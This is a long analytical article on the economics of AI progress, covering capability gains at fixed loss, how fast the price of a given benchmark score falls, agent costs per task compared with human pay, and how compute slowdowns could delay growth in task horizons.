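Ivanov estimated how quickly models improve when their loss stays the same. The study covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. It predicts each model's ECI score from two things, the log-perplexity of its base model and its release date:

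ECI = a − b × log-perplexity + c × date

Ivanov estimates c, the yearly gain at a fixed loss, at 6.9 points, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress (52%, with an interval of 35 to 75%) would have happened without any improvement in loss. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores.

The release date is a proxy for everything except the loss that changed over time, including reinforcement learning and more computation per answer. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the best closed models. The share was probably higher at OpenAI when it introduced reasoning models. OpenAI gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 in less than a year, which would have taken more than three years at Ivanov's rate.

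### Why the capability indices show no break

If lower loss makes models more capable, a sudden improvement in loss should also produce a sudden gain in capability. METR finds no change in the rate of progress in early 2026 on either the ECI or its own index, the MCI. Epoch AI did find an acceleration in capability measures, but it came with the first reasoning models in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was hardly changing.

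METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed a reason on 5 December in a research note, *Possible explanation for trend break discrepancies*. They present it as a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports. As Techkoll describes it, models differ both in how well the base model predicts a single token, which loss measures, and in how effectively they use many output tokens, for example to reason through a problem before answering. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so a model can score higher on them by improving either ability.

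From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's models learned to make much better use of long reasoning while their base models stayed nearly the same, so index scores rose without a matching fall in loss. In 2026 the base models improved quickly. If the indices kept rising at the same pace, gains from long reasoning must have slowed at about the same time. That timing would be a convenient coincidence, but it is plausible if OpenAI moved researchers and computing capacity from reinforcement learning back to pretraining.

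Researchers could test the hypothesis by making OpenAI's models answer benchmark questions without intermediate reasoning. If the hypothesis is right, scores should follow the loss, with little progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and a clear acceleration afterwards. If scores still did not accelerate, the fall in loss would probably reflect something that benchmarks do not measure, such as greater familiarity with the style of code in OpenAI's test set.

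An index of the best models from all companies can also hide changes at a single company. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, separates the ECI by developer. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that each company's single acceleration came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later. Comparing each company's loss with its own index scores would therefore be a better test than comparing OpenAI's loss with the industry's best results.

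## How fast does the price of a given ability fall?

From April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of reaching a fixed score on hard benchmarks fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 12 a year. Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on those benchmarks rose at least threefold a year.

### From price lists to a trend line

Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) uses a simple method. The researchers choose a benchmark score, usually one that was a record at the time, and list every model that has reached it in order of release. They keep a model only if it was cheaper than all the earlier ones on the list. Then they fit a straight line to the logarithms of the prices:

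ln price = a − r × t

If t is in years, the price falls by a factor of e^r each year. The price is an average that gives the input price three times the weight of the output price, so a model that costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens has a price of $8 per million.

The table shows the models that the method keeps for GPT-4's score on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, which was 33%.

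| Date | Cheapest model so far | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The fitted line has an r of about 3.7, which means a 40-fold fall each year. Using only the first and last prices gives 27-fold. Most of the fall came in the six months after November 2023, and the price hardly moved after that, so neither number describes the path well.

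Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score fell 9- to 900-fold a year across six benchmarks and a range of scores, with a median of 50-fold. Using only data from January 2024 onward raised the median to 200-fold.

### Price per token and price per result

Price per token is misleading when models need different numbers of tokens. Suppose an older model completes a benchmark with 2 million tokens at $10 per million, for a total of $20. A newer model gets the same score and costs $2 per million tokens, but it reasons at length and uses 15 million, for a total of $30. The price per token has fallen by 80%, but the same result costs 50% more.

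The error can also go the other way. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) relays an Epoch AI comparison on university-level mathematics. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27%. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 at its low-effort setting needed 5 million for the same score. Even at three times the price per token, its answers would have cost about a third as much.

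Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its main analysis for this reason. It also checked six of its trends against the full cost of running the benchmark and found similar declines. In the trend where the two measures differed most, the price per token fell 400-fold a year and the cost per run fell 200-fold a year.

Prices are also harder to compare for agents, because they reread the whole conversation at every step. Sellers charge much less for this cached text, and the usual average of input and output prices leaves out that lower rate. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 at the same input and output prices as Fable 5 ($10 and $50 per million tokens) but cut the cached rate from $1 to $0.25. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, estimates that this made the model 70 to 75% cheaper for coding agents, because cached text accounts for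 96 to 99% of token spending.

That saving is probably too high if the percentage refers to the number of tokens rather than the money spent on them. Suppose 97% of an agent's tokens are cached, 2% are new input and 1% are output. A million tokens then cost $1.67 with Fable 5 and $0.94 with Fable 5.1, a saving of 44%. This is still a large fall in price, and a chart of standard token prices would not show it.

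### The cost of whole benchmarks

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, avoid the problem by pricing complete benchmark runs. They multiply the tokens that each model used by the lowest price on the market at the time. Their data cover GPQA Diamond, a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest, and the programming problems of SWE-bench Verified. They then estimate how cost depends on score and date:

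ln cost = β₀ + β₁ × ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) + β₂ × t

Here, s is the share of correct answers, and β₂ is the yearly change in log cost for models with equal scores. The main results use only the best-value models, those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall, best-value models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
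| Mock AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | 1.6-fold |

The programming estimate relies on 13 prices, and its interval includes the possibility that prices did not fall. SWE-bench Verified is the closest of the three benchmarks to METR's tasks, so the price trend is least certain for the kind of work that time horizons measure.

These rates are far below Epoch AI's median of 50-fold. Gundlach and colleagues say this is because they count the extra tokens that newer models use, their data begin later, and they have nearly ten times as many models per benchmark.

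Studies that do not fix the level of ability find even slower declines. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or roughly threefold a year. Within the cheapest tier of models, prices halved every 1.10 years, or fell 1.9-fold a year. Models in that tier are much more capable in 2026 than they were in 2023, so the price of a tier falls more slowly than the price of a given ability.

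### Why the steepest declines are the least reliable

The 900-fold figure at the top of Epoch AI's range comes from a line fitted to four prices. GPT-4o scored 53% on GPQA Diamond in May 2024 and cost $7.50 per million tokens. In December, Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, reached the same score at $0.12. The price of that score had fallen 62-fold in seven months, and the fitted line extends that pace to a full year.

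Phi 4's score equaled GPT-4o's. If it had scored one point lower, the method would have excluded it. Fitting the line to the next models to qualify, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, gives a price decline of about 150-fold a year instead of 900-fold. Epoch AI puts the standard error of its own scores on this benchmark at around three points, so chance could easily have determined whether Phi 4 qualified.

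Prices often fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a score. The first model to do so is usually large, and its seller has no rivals at that level. Other companies then catch up with smaller models and compete on price. A few years later, the price may be only cents per million tokens, and developers have little reason to build a cheaper model with outdated abilities. Gundlach and colleagues found that costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores, but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. On the mock AIME, a $0.10 run could match the score of a run that had cost $1.00 about three months earlier.

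But the rapid phase can start late. The price of GPT-4-level performance fell only by a factor of 2.5 in the model's first eight months, because rivals took about a year to match it. In either case, a rate measured during the rapid phase is a poor guide to the price several years later.

Benchmarks whose questions have leaked into training data exaggerate the decline further. Suppose the cheapest model that can score 50% without memorized answers costs $2 per run. A smaller model that costs $0.20 can solve only 40% of the questions, but it has memorized the answers to one sixth of them. It gets all of those right and 40% of the rest, so it also scores 50%. The price of a 50% score has fallen tenfold, even though a model that can actually solve half the questions still costs $2. Developers can cause a similar effect without a leak by choosing training data that resembles the test, and Epoch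 AI thinks this has become more common since 2024.

### ARC Prize's cost per task

The ARC Prize Foundation publishes a cost beside each score on its ARC-AGI tests. In the first two versions, a model must work out the rule behind a visual puzzle from a few examples. The third puts agents in unfamiliar interactive environments. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots cost per task against score and connects each model's results at different levels of reasoning effort, so readers can see how much each extra point costs.

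Among these records, the price fell most steeply on the first version of the ARC-AGI benchmark. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. Gundlach and colleagues put the cost at about $3,000 per task, while *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, an article from deeplearning.ai, gives roughly $4,500. By the end of July 2026, a Chinese model with downloadable weights scored 89.0% at $0.02 per task, according to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*. The cost per task therefore fell at least 150,000-fold in 19 months, or more than 1,600-fold a year.

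The starting price was unusually high because this o3 run used 172 times as much compute as a more economical run, which scored lower. If cost was proportional to compute, the economical run cost $17 to $26 per task. Measured from that price, the decline is still about 70- to 90-fold a year. ARC Prize keeps the test puzzles it uses for these scores off the public web, which limits leaks. But it also publishes similar puzzles that developers can train on, so the price of solving ARC puzzles has probably fallen faster than the price of reasoning in general.

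ARC Prize also runs a contest that limits the computing entrants can use and compares their scores. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. If the limits were similar in both years, this is a large gain in ability for about the same amount of computing. But the contest systems are built specifically for these puzzles, so their progress may not carry over to general-purpose models.

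### Prices in 2026

The table gives list prices from the second half of 2026 in dollars per million tokens, plus DeepSeek V4 Flash's April launch price. The figures come from Woolf and from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The last column uses Epoch AI's three-to-one weighted average.

| Model | Date of price | Input | Output | Cached input | Average |
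|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | $10 | $50 | $0.25 | $20 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | $8 | $40 | $0.40 | $16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | $4 | $20 | $0.20 | $8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | $2 | $10 | $0.10 | $4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | September | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 | $0.20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | April | $0.14 | $0.28 | $0.0028 | $0.18 |

Artificial Analysis, which combines many benchmarks into one index and records the cost per task, found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of the cost. The two models were released only two and a half months apart, which is too short a period to give a yearly rate. Models with equal index scores can also differ in specific abilities. For example, GPT-6.2 Sol did worse than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents.

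Average prices across the market can fall even when no seller changes a price. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price, weighted by tokens sold, fell 39% between October and November. List prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, were much steadier. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026) found that 83% of 374 paid models kept the same price all month, and that the others had 129 cuts and 123 increases.

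Customers switching to cheaper models could explain much of the difference. If half of all tokens cost $10 per million and half cost $1, the average is $5.50. If the cheap model's share rises to 70%, the average falls to $3.70, a drop of about a third, with no change in either price. The 39% fall therefore doesn't measure how quickly a given ability gets cheaper.

### What makes the same ability cheaper

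Gundlach and colleagues try to separate the causes of the price decline by comparing all models with open-weight ones. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the hardware. They attribute any decline beyond that of open-weight models to shrinking profit margins on closed models, then divide the rest by the improvement in chips. The factors in each column below multiply to the total.

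| Cause | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Competition and thinner margins | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Cheaper chips | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Everything else, including smaller models and better software | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Total yearly fall | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The chip figure is based on the cost of a given amount of computing falling by 30% a year. But the underlying estimate is that performance per dollar rises by 30% a year, a factor of 1.3, which Tadepalli also gives. Using 1.3 raises the last factor to about 3.5.

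A bigger weakness is that the factor of about three applies only to the best-value open models. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open model, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, and the uncertainty interval includes an increase in cost. Closed models may also have improved faster for technical reasons, and this method would wrongly attribute that difference to competition.

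The "everything else" factor includes better serving software, which can process many customers' requests together so that the chips load the model's parameters from memory once for all of them. It also includes quantization, which reduces the memory needed by storing each parameter with fewer digits. The investment firm a16z expected some of these gains to slow and was unsure how much further quantization could go.

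Smaller models cost less to run because producing each token takes about two operations per parameter. Developers can partly compensate for the smaller size by training on more text. Replacing a 70-billion-parameter model with a 10-billion-parameter one trained on seven times as much text leaves the training compute unchanged but cuts the arithmetic per token to a seventh. The smaller model would probably be somewhat less capable, so matching the larger one takes extra training compute, which the developer pays for once. Mixture-of-experts designs also need less arithmetic per token.

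Distillation may help explain why prices fall fastest at high scores, where a strong model to distill from has only recently become available. It also makes part of the decline depend on other companies continuing to build expensive models.

Price cuts on an existing model help separate these causes, because a smaller or better-trained model cannot explain them. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Luna in June 2026 and cut its price by 80% five weeks later. If the model did not change, the cut must have come from cheaper serving or a lower margin. Woolf points to competition, because without the cut Luna would have compared badly with DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost. Anthropic said it cut prices with Opus 5.5 in September because the model takes less compute to serve than Opus 5.

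Such cuts used to be rare. Gundlach and colleagues, whose data run to November 2025, found only one case of a company changing the token price of a closed model after release. Competition has therefore probably contributed more to falling prices in 2026 than it did in 2024 and 2025. Cheaper chips probably did not cause the most recent declines, because the rental price of AI chips rose in November, according to EconoTimes. Price cuts driven by competition cannot continue indefinitely, because margins can shrink only so far.

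### The best model costs more to run

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on their three benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The cost rose even though tokens became cheaper, because slightly better scores took many more tokens. The exact rates are uncertain because only five to seven models set records on each benchmark.

Higher spending accounts for part of the apparent progress. On GPQA Diamond, the best-value models' odds of answering correctly grew about 3.7-fold a year, but only twofold a year when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of the run fixed. The difference between the two rates was much smaller for mathematics and programming. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning improved those skills without directly making the models more expensive to run.

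The token price of OpenAI's most capable general model has both fallen and risen. By the three-to-one average, it fell from $37.50 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to $7.50 for GPT-4o in May 2024. It was $11.25 for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, rose to $20 for GPT-6 Astra in September, and fell to $16 for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A task on the Artificial Analysis index costs about $4 with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).

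New and harder tests are also expensive to run. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That is more than twice the $10,000 limit in the notes to ARC Prize's leaderboard.

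## Are longer horizons bought with higher spending per task?

Running an agent on tasks at its time horizon costs more than it used to, mainly because those tasks are longer. On METR's software tasks, a successful run typically costs a few percent of what a person would be paid for the same work, and that share has not risen as horizons have grown. On open-ended problems, however, an agent can keep adding costs for small gains until hiring a person would be cheaper.

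### How an agent's bill adds up

Agents re-read the whole conversation at every step because a language model keeps no memory between steps. If every step adds a tokens to the conversation, then over n steps the agent re-reads

a × n(n − 1)/2

tokens. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the re-reading.

The table shows the cost of a run at the September 2026 rates for Claude Fable 5.1, assuming each step adds 1,000 tokens, 300 written by the model and 700 returned by its tools.

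| | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Re-read text, at $0.25 per million tokens | $1.24 | $4.98 |
| New text from tools, at $10 | $0.70 | $1.40 |
| Text the model writes, at $50 | $1.50 | $3.00 |
| Total | $3.44 | $9.38 |

Twice as many steps cost 2.7 times as much. Without the discount on re-read text, the shorter run would cost about $52. Some scaffolds also replace old parts of the conversation with a summary once it gets too long, which stops the cost per step from rising further. Re-read text often counts toward token limits too, so the 100-step run uses about 5 million tokens even though the model writes only 30,000.

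Retries add to the cost. If attempts are independent and someone can tell which ones worked, the expected cost of one success is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. METR (2026) includes this measure in a review of ways to score agents by spending. At a 50% success rate, the $3.44 run costs $6.88 per success. But agents usually get the same result each time they try a task, so paying for another attempt after a failure often doesn't help.

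### More tokens help, up to a point

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how success grows with the token budget. They ran six models on five benchmarks with token limits well above the usual ones, and recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first reached its best answer.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain |
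|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

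The two software benchmarks already had generous limits, and most of the benefit came before agents reached those limits. The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied greatly between models. Ordinary users might see less improvement, because agents in the study could submit up to 999 answers per run, and in half of the runs the researchers told them whether each answer was right.

Older agents soon stopped benefiting from extra tokens because they lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. AISI found that this began to change in November 2025, when new models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger on cybersecurity tasks.

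However, spending more would not by itself let an old model match newer ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models mainly solve harder tasks and solve them more consistently, while token savings are less widespread. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to make up the difference. Larger models also get more out of each token on long, hard tasks. Higher spending per task is therefore unlikely to explain most of the growth in horizons since 2019, though it could explain some of it.

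### Ord's estimate of the hourly cost

Ord could not calculate agents' cost per human hour from METR's total spending, because METR often keeps spending long after a model's performance has stopped improving. Ord instead used a chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5 that shows how each model's 50% horizon grows as the spending limit per task rises.

Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, so points with the same cost per human hour lie on a line with a slope of 1. For each model, Ord drew the cheapest such line that touches its curve. The point of contact is the model's "sweet spot". Each extra dollar extends the horizon by more than the last one did before this point, and by less after it. The hourly cost at the sweet spot ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer.

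A model's hourly cost was much higher near the limit of its ability. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour where its curve began to level off. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour for two-hour tasks, the same as a person. The cost of one task therefore rose about 25-fold, from about $10 to $240, while the task became 2.7 times as long. o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of 1.5 hours, where it failed half of the time.

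Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour. Ord regards this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that METR's trend depends partly on unsustainable growth in inference compute. If so, an agent that can do a given task would at first be too expensive to use for it, and practical use would fall further and further behind METR's chart.

Ord was cautious about the dollar amounts because METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's reasoning models from the costs of an earlier model, o1. The correct prices could be several times lower. Ord also had curves for only a few models and did not plot hourly cost against release date, which would be necessary to show a trend.

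### Longer tasks or a larger share of human pay?

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for higher spending per task. An agent may be doing work that would have taken a person longer, or it may be spending more relative to what the person would have cost. Only the second brings agents closer to the point where hiring a person is cheaper, because people also charge more for longer jobs.

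Redwood Research, an AI safety group, expects an agent's costs to rise in proportion to task length at first, as a person's do. Beyond some length, each further gain requires much more spending. With a better model, costs stay proportional up to a greater length, so the agent can do longer tasks at the same share of human cost. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, but its charts illustrate the idea with invented data. It allows for exceptions, such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably relied on spending much more relative to human cost.

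A reader of the post proposed a simple test: check whether spending per task doubles faster than the horizon. If spending doubles every T months and the horizon every H months, the yearly change in cost per human hour is

2^(12/T − 12/H)

For example, if the horizon doubles every four months and spending per task doubles every three, the hourly cost doubles each year. If spending doubles only every six months, the hourly cost halves each year.

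AISI's *More compute, more capability* provides some evidence that longer tasks take more tokens in total but no more per hour of human work. It compares the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve each of 211 METR software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks with the time a skilled person would take. The number of tokens grows as human time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1. Tokens per human hour stay constant if the power is 1, but if it is 0.7, a task ten times as long takes only five times as many tokens, so tokens per human hour fall by half.

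That supports Redwood Research's view, but the only long tasks agents have solved may be ones that happen to need few tokens. AISI's rough examples also imply that token use grows much faster with task length than in its fitted power law, with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one.

### The two calculations for GPT-5

METR publishes the number of tokens used in each run. A later reanalysis multiplied these counts by each model's price on OpenRouter to estimate what agents spent, then compared the result with the cost of a person doing the same task. The comparison used successful runs on tasks close to each model's 50% horizon. Current frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as a person, and the ratio showed no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

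If the ratio of an agent's cost to a person's is constant, spending per task has been doubling about as fast as the horizon. At a ratio of 3%, a 40-hour task would cost about $144 with an agent that has a horizon that long, such as GPT-6 Astra, compared with $4,800 for a person paid $120 an hour.

The results for GPT-5 show why this conclusion differs so much from Ord's. The share in the last column is based on an assumed cost of $120 an hour for a person.

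| Calculation for GPT-5 | Task length | Cost | Cost per human hour | Share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's reading of METR's chart | 2 hours | $240 | $120 | 100% |
| Similar method with updated data | 1 to 2 hours | more than $10 | at least $5 | at least 4% |
| Median successful run | 1 to 2 hours | $1.29 | about $0.90 | under 1% |

Part of the gap between the first two rows comes from prices, because METR's chart used o1's costs as a stand-in for GPT-5's. The rows also use somewhat different data and horizons, so one can't attribute the whole difference to prices.

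The second and third rows differ because Ord divides the spending limit needed to reach a given horizon by the length of that horizon. The horizon comes from a curve fitted to results on tasks of every length, including successes on tasks much longer than the horizon, so the limit has to be high enough to pay for those long tasks too.

Suppose an agent spends $1 on every task for each hour the task would take a human. It has a two-hour horizon but sometimes succeeds at eight-hour tasks, which cost $8. With a limit of $2 per task, all its successes on tasks longer than two hours count as failures, and the fitted curve crosses 50% at less than two hours. The limit has to be $8 for the agent to reach its two-hour horizon. Ord's method then gives $8 ÷ 2, or $4 an hour, although the agent never spent more than $1 an hour.

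The reanalysis found that this method overstated the typical hourly cost of a successful run by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model. Because the error varies so much, the method is also unreliable for judging whether hourly costs are rising.

Ord calculates how much a buyer must be willing to spend on any one task to get the published horizon. With a limit of about $10 per task, GPT-5's horizon is about 2 hours instead of 3.5. At the recent pace of growth, that difference equals about three months of progress.

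### Paying for failures and for checking

The $1.29 covers only successful runs, but a customer also pays for failures. If half of the attempts succeed, each success comes with one failure on average. Even if a failure cost ten times as much as a success, each completed task would cost $1.29 + $12.90, or about $14. A person would cost about $170 for a 1.4-hour task, so the agent would still cost about 8% as much.

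Including failed runs raised the median cost noticeably for o1-preview, o1 and o3, but made little difference for most other models. The reanalysis also had to assume that half the tokens were input and half output. The resulting estimates were reasonably close to the exact costs recorded for a few tasks, but the assumption adds uncertainty to every dollar figure.

Human review can cost more than running the agent. At $120 an hour, 15 minutes of checking costs $30, more than 20 times the cost of GPT-5's median successful run. If an employer has to check two attempts to get one good result, the review costs $60. METR's tasks avoid this expense because a program checks the answers, so agents will cost more relative to humans on work that someone has to inspect.

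### When a person becomes the better buy

Cunningham (2026) argues in *Expenditure on Agents* that, for most tasks, agents either cost less than people or can't do the task at all. If so, spending more produces quick gains at first and almost none afterwards.

Optimization problems are an exception because there is always something left to improve. For these problems, METR (2026) introduced the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better value only below that budget. METR tested the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

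Two experienced contestants told METR that making training 1% faster takes around 16 hours of work, which METR prices at roughly $2,500. METR then had agents try to improve the record from March 2026. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested the final programs. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports real improvements of about 1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8.

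These runs cost around $10,000 each, enough to pay people for an improvement of about 4%, at METR's estimated rate. The expenditure horizons were between $0 and $3,300. Computing for experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, so cheaper tokens alone would not have reduced the bill much. METR thinks a better setup would have cut costs considerably, but would probably not have produced larger improvements, because the agents had largely run out of useful ideas.

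The problem is a hard test for agents, because people had already put an estimated $250,000 of effort into it. Still, it shows that the low cost ratios on METR's software tasks do not apply to all research. How much a company spends on agents will depend partly on how much of its work has no natural endpoint.

### Spending per researcher at OpenAI

According to OpenAI's November 2026 report on research acceleration, the median researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. That is 2.5 times the cost of an eight-hour day at Ord's rate of $120 an hour. OpenAI's own cost is probably lower, since list prices include a profit margin.

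The $2,400 figure does not show what agents spend on each task, because a researcher may run many agents at once. But it is hard to reconcile with a cost ratio of 3%. At that ratio, $2,400 a day per researcher would buy work that would take people about 670 hours, or more than 80 working days. OpenAI does not report gains anywhere near that large. Much of the spending may go to failed attempts, open-ended searches like the NanoGPT runs, or extra experiments and checks that nobody would pay a person to do.

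### The horizon at fixed cost

A horizon at fixed cost would separate improvements in agents from increases in their budgets. It is the task length h at which

P(the agent succeeds and spends no more than B) = 50%

where B is the most that the agent may spend on the task. METR's standard horizon does not fix B, although this matters little if the agent has already stopped improving by the time it reaches its limit.

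B can be set in three ways, depending on the question. A fixed number of tokens measures how well models use a given amount of text. A fixed share of human cost tests whether agents remain worth using instead of people as tasks get longer. A fixed number of dollars shows what a customer with an unchanging budget can get.

AISI has measured the first kind of trend on cybersecurity tasks, using horizons at 80% reliability. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the horizon has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI keeps the limit this low partly because models otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens, which would shorten a 4.7-month doubling time to 2.9 months. The best models' horizon was about 2 hours with the smaller limit and 14 hours with the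 larger one, so raising the limit 20-fold made the horizon about seven times as long.

The reanalysis of METR's runs measured the second kind by estimating the chance that an agent would succeed on a task of a given length and multiplying it by the chance that a successful run would cost less than a set fraction of human pay. Among models released since 2024, the horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending was unlimited or capped at a quarter, an eighth or a thirty-second of human cost. The strictest cap allows $3.75 for each hour a human would need, at the wage Ord used. This is the strongest evidence that the growth in METR's horizons did not depend on agents costing an increasing share of human pay.

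However, these caps allow more dollars as tasks get longer. No one appears to have published a trend for a fixed dollar budget, and it could be slower. Once $10 is too little to finish the tasks the best agent can do, the horizon at $10 can grow only as fast as the cost of having an agent do an hour of human work falls. The price of a fixed score on SWE-bench Verified fell by a factor of about 4.7 a year, though that estimate is very uncertain. If agents' cost per hour of human work fell at the same rate, the horizon at $10 would double every 5.4 months.

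## What drives the two trends, and what could slow or speed them up?

Developers' growing spending on computing and research drives both longer task horizons and more compute-efficient training. It pays for larger training runs and for experiments that improve the methods. Compute may grow more slowly from about 2028 because of its cost. Using AI for AI research works against this slowdown, and may already have made progress considerably faster at Anthropic.

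### How horizons could depend on compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connect horizons to compute in three steps. First, they assume that the horizon Y depends only on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, A:

Y = F(A × C)

Second, they assume that methods improve through experiments, which need compute of their own, E:

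growth rate of A = constant × E^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ determines how much running more experiments helps, and β determines how quickly improvements become harder to find. If E grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate.

Third, they assume that training and experiments each take a fixed share of a developer's research compute, so both grow at the same rate g. The horizon then grows at

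growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the methods stay the same. If γ is constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, so the horizon grows about 0.89 times as fast as compute. If compute quadruples every year, the horizon doubles every 6.8 months, close to the long-run pace METR measured. If compute only doubles every year, the horizon doubles every 13.6 months.

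The same equations imply that training methods become about 3.7 times as efficient each year when compute quadruples annually, and about 1.9 times as efficient when it doubles. Slower growth in compute would therefore slow both trends. Whitfill and colleagues use METR's time horizons to estimate that efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, but the interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

To test whether γ is constant, they used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models differ in size but share methods. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose almost linearly with training compute over about four orders of magnitude. But they inferred most of these horizons from benchmark scores, and the trend flattened somewhat for the largest models. They call the evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive.

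### What a compute slowdown would delay

For the forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which The Information reported in 2025. In the forecast, compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

| Milestone | Delay compared with a steady trend |
|---|---|
| One-week horizon at 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month horizon at 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
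| One-month horizon at 80% reliability | 7 years |
| One-week horizon at 50%, if extra compute helps less and less | 7 years |

A slowdown delays distant milestones most because more of the growth toward them happens after it begins. If the doubling time lengthens from 7 months to 14 in 2028, a horizon two doublings beyond the 2028 level arrives 14 months late, and one six doublings beyond it arrives 42 months late.

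The projected dates are outdated because they assume a seven-month doubling time. GPT-6 Astra reached a horizon of about a working week in November 2026, before the projected slowdown. The proportional rule could still hold at the newer pace, and halving the growth of compute would then lengthen the doubling time from 3.6 to 7.2 months. But the rule does not explain why horizons began growing faster in 2024, since developers' compute was not growing any faster.

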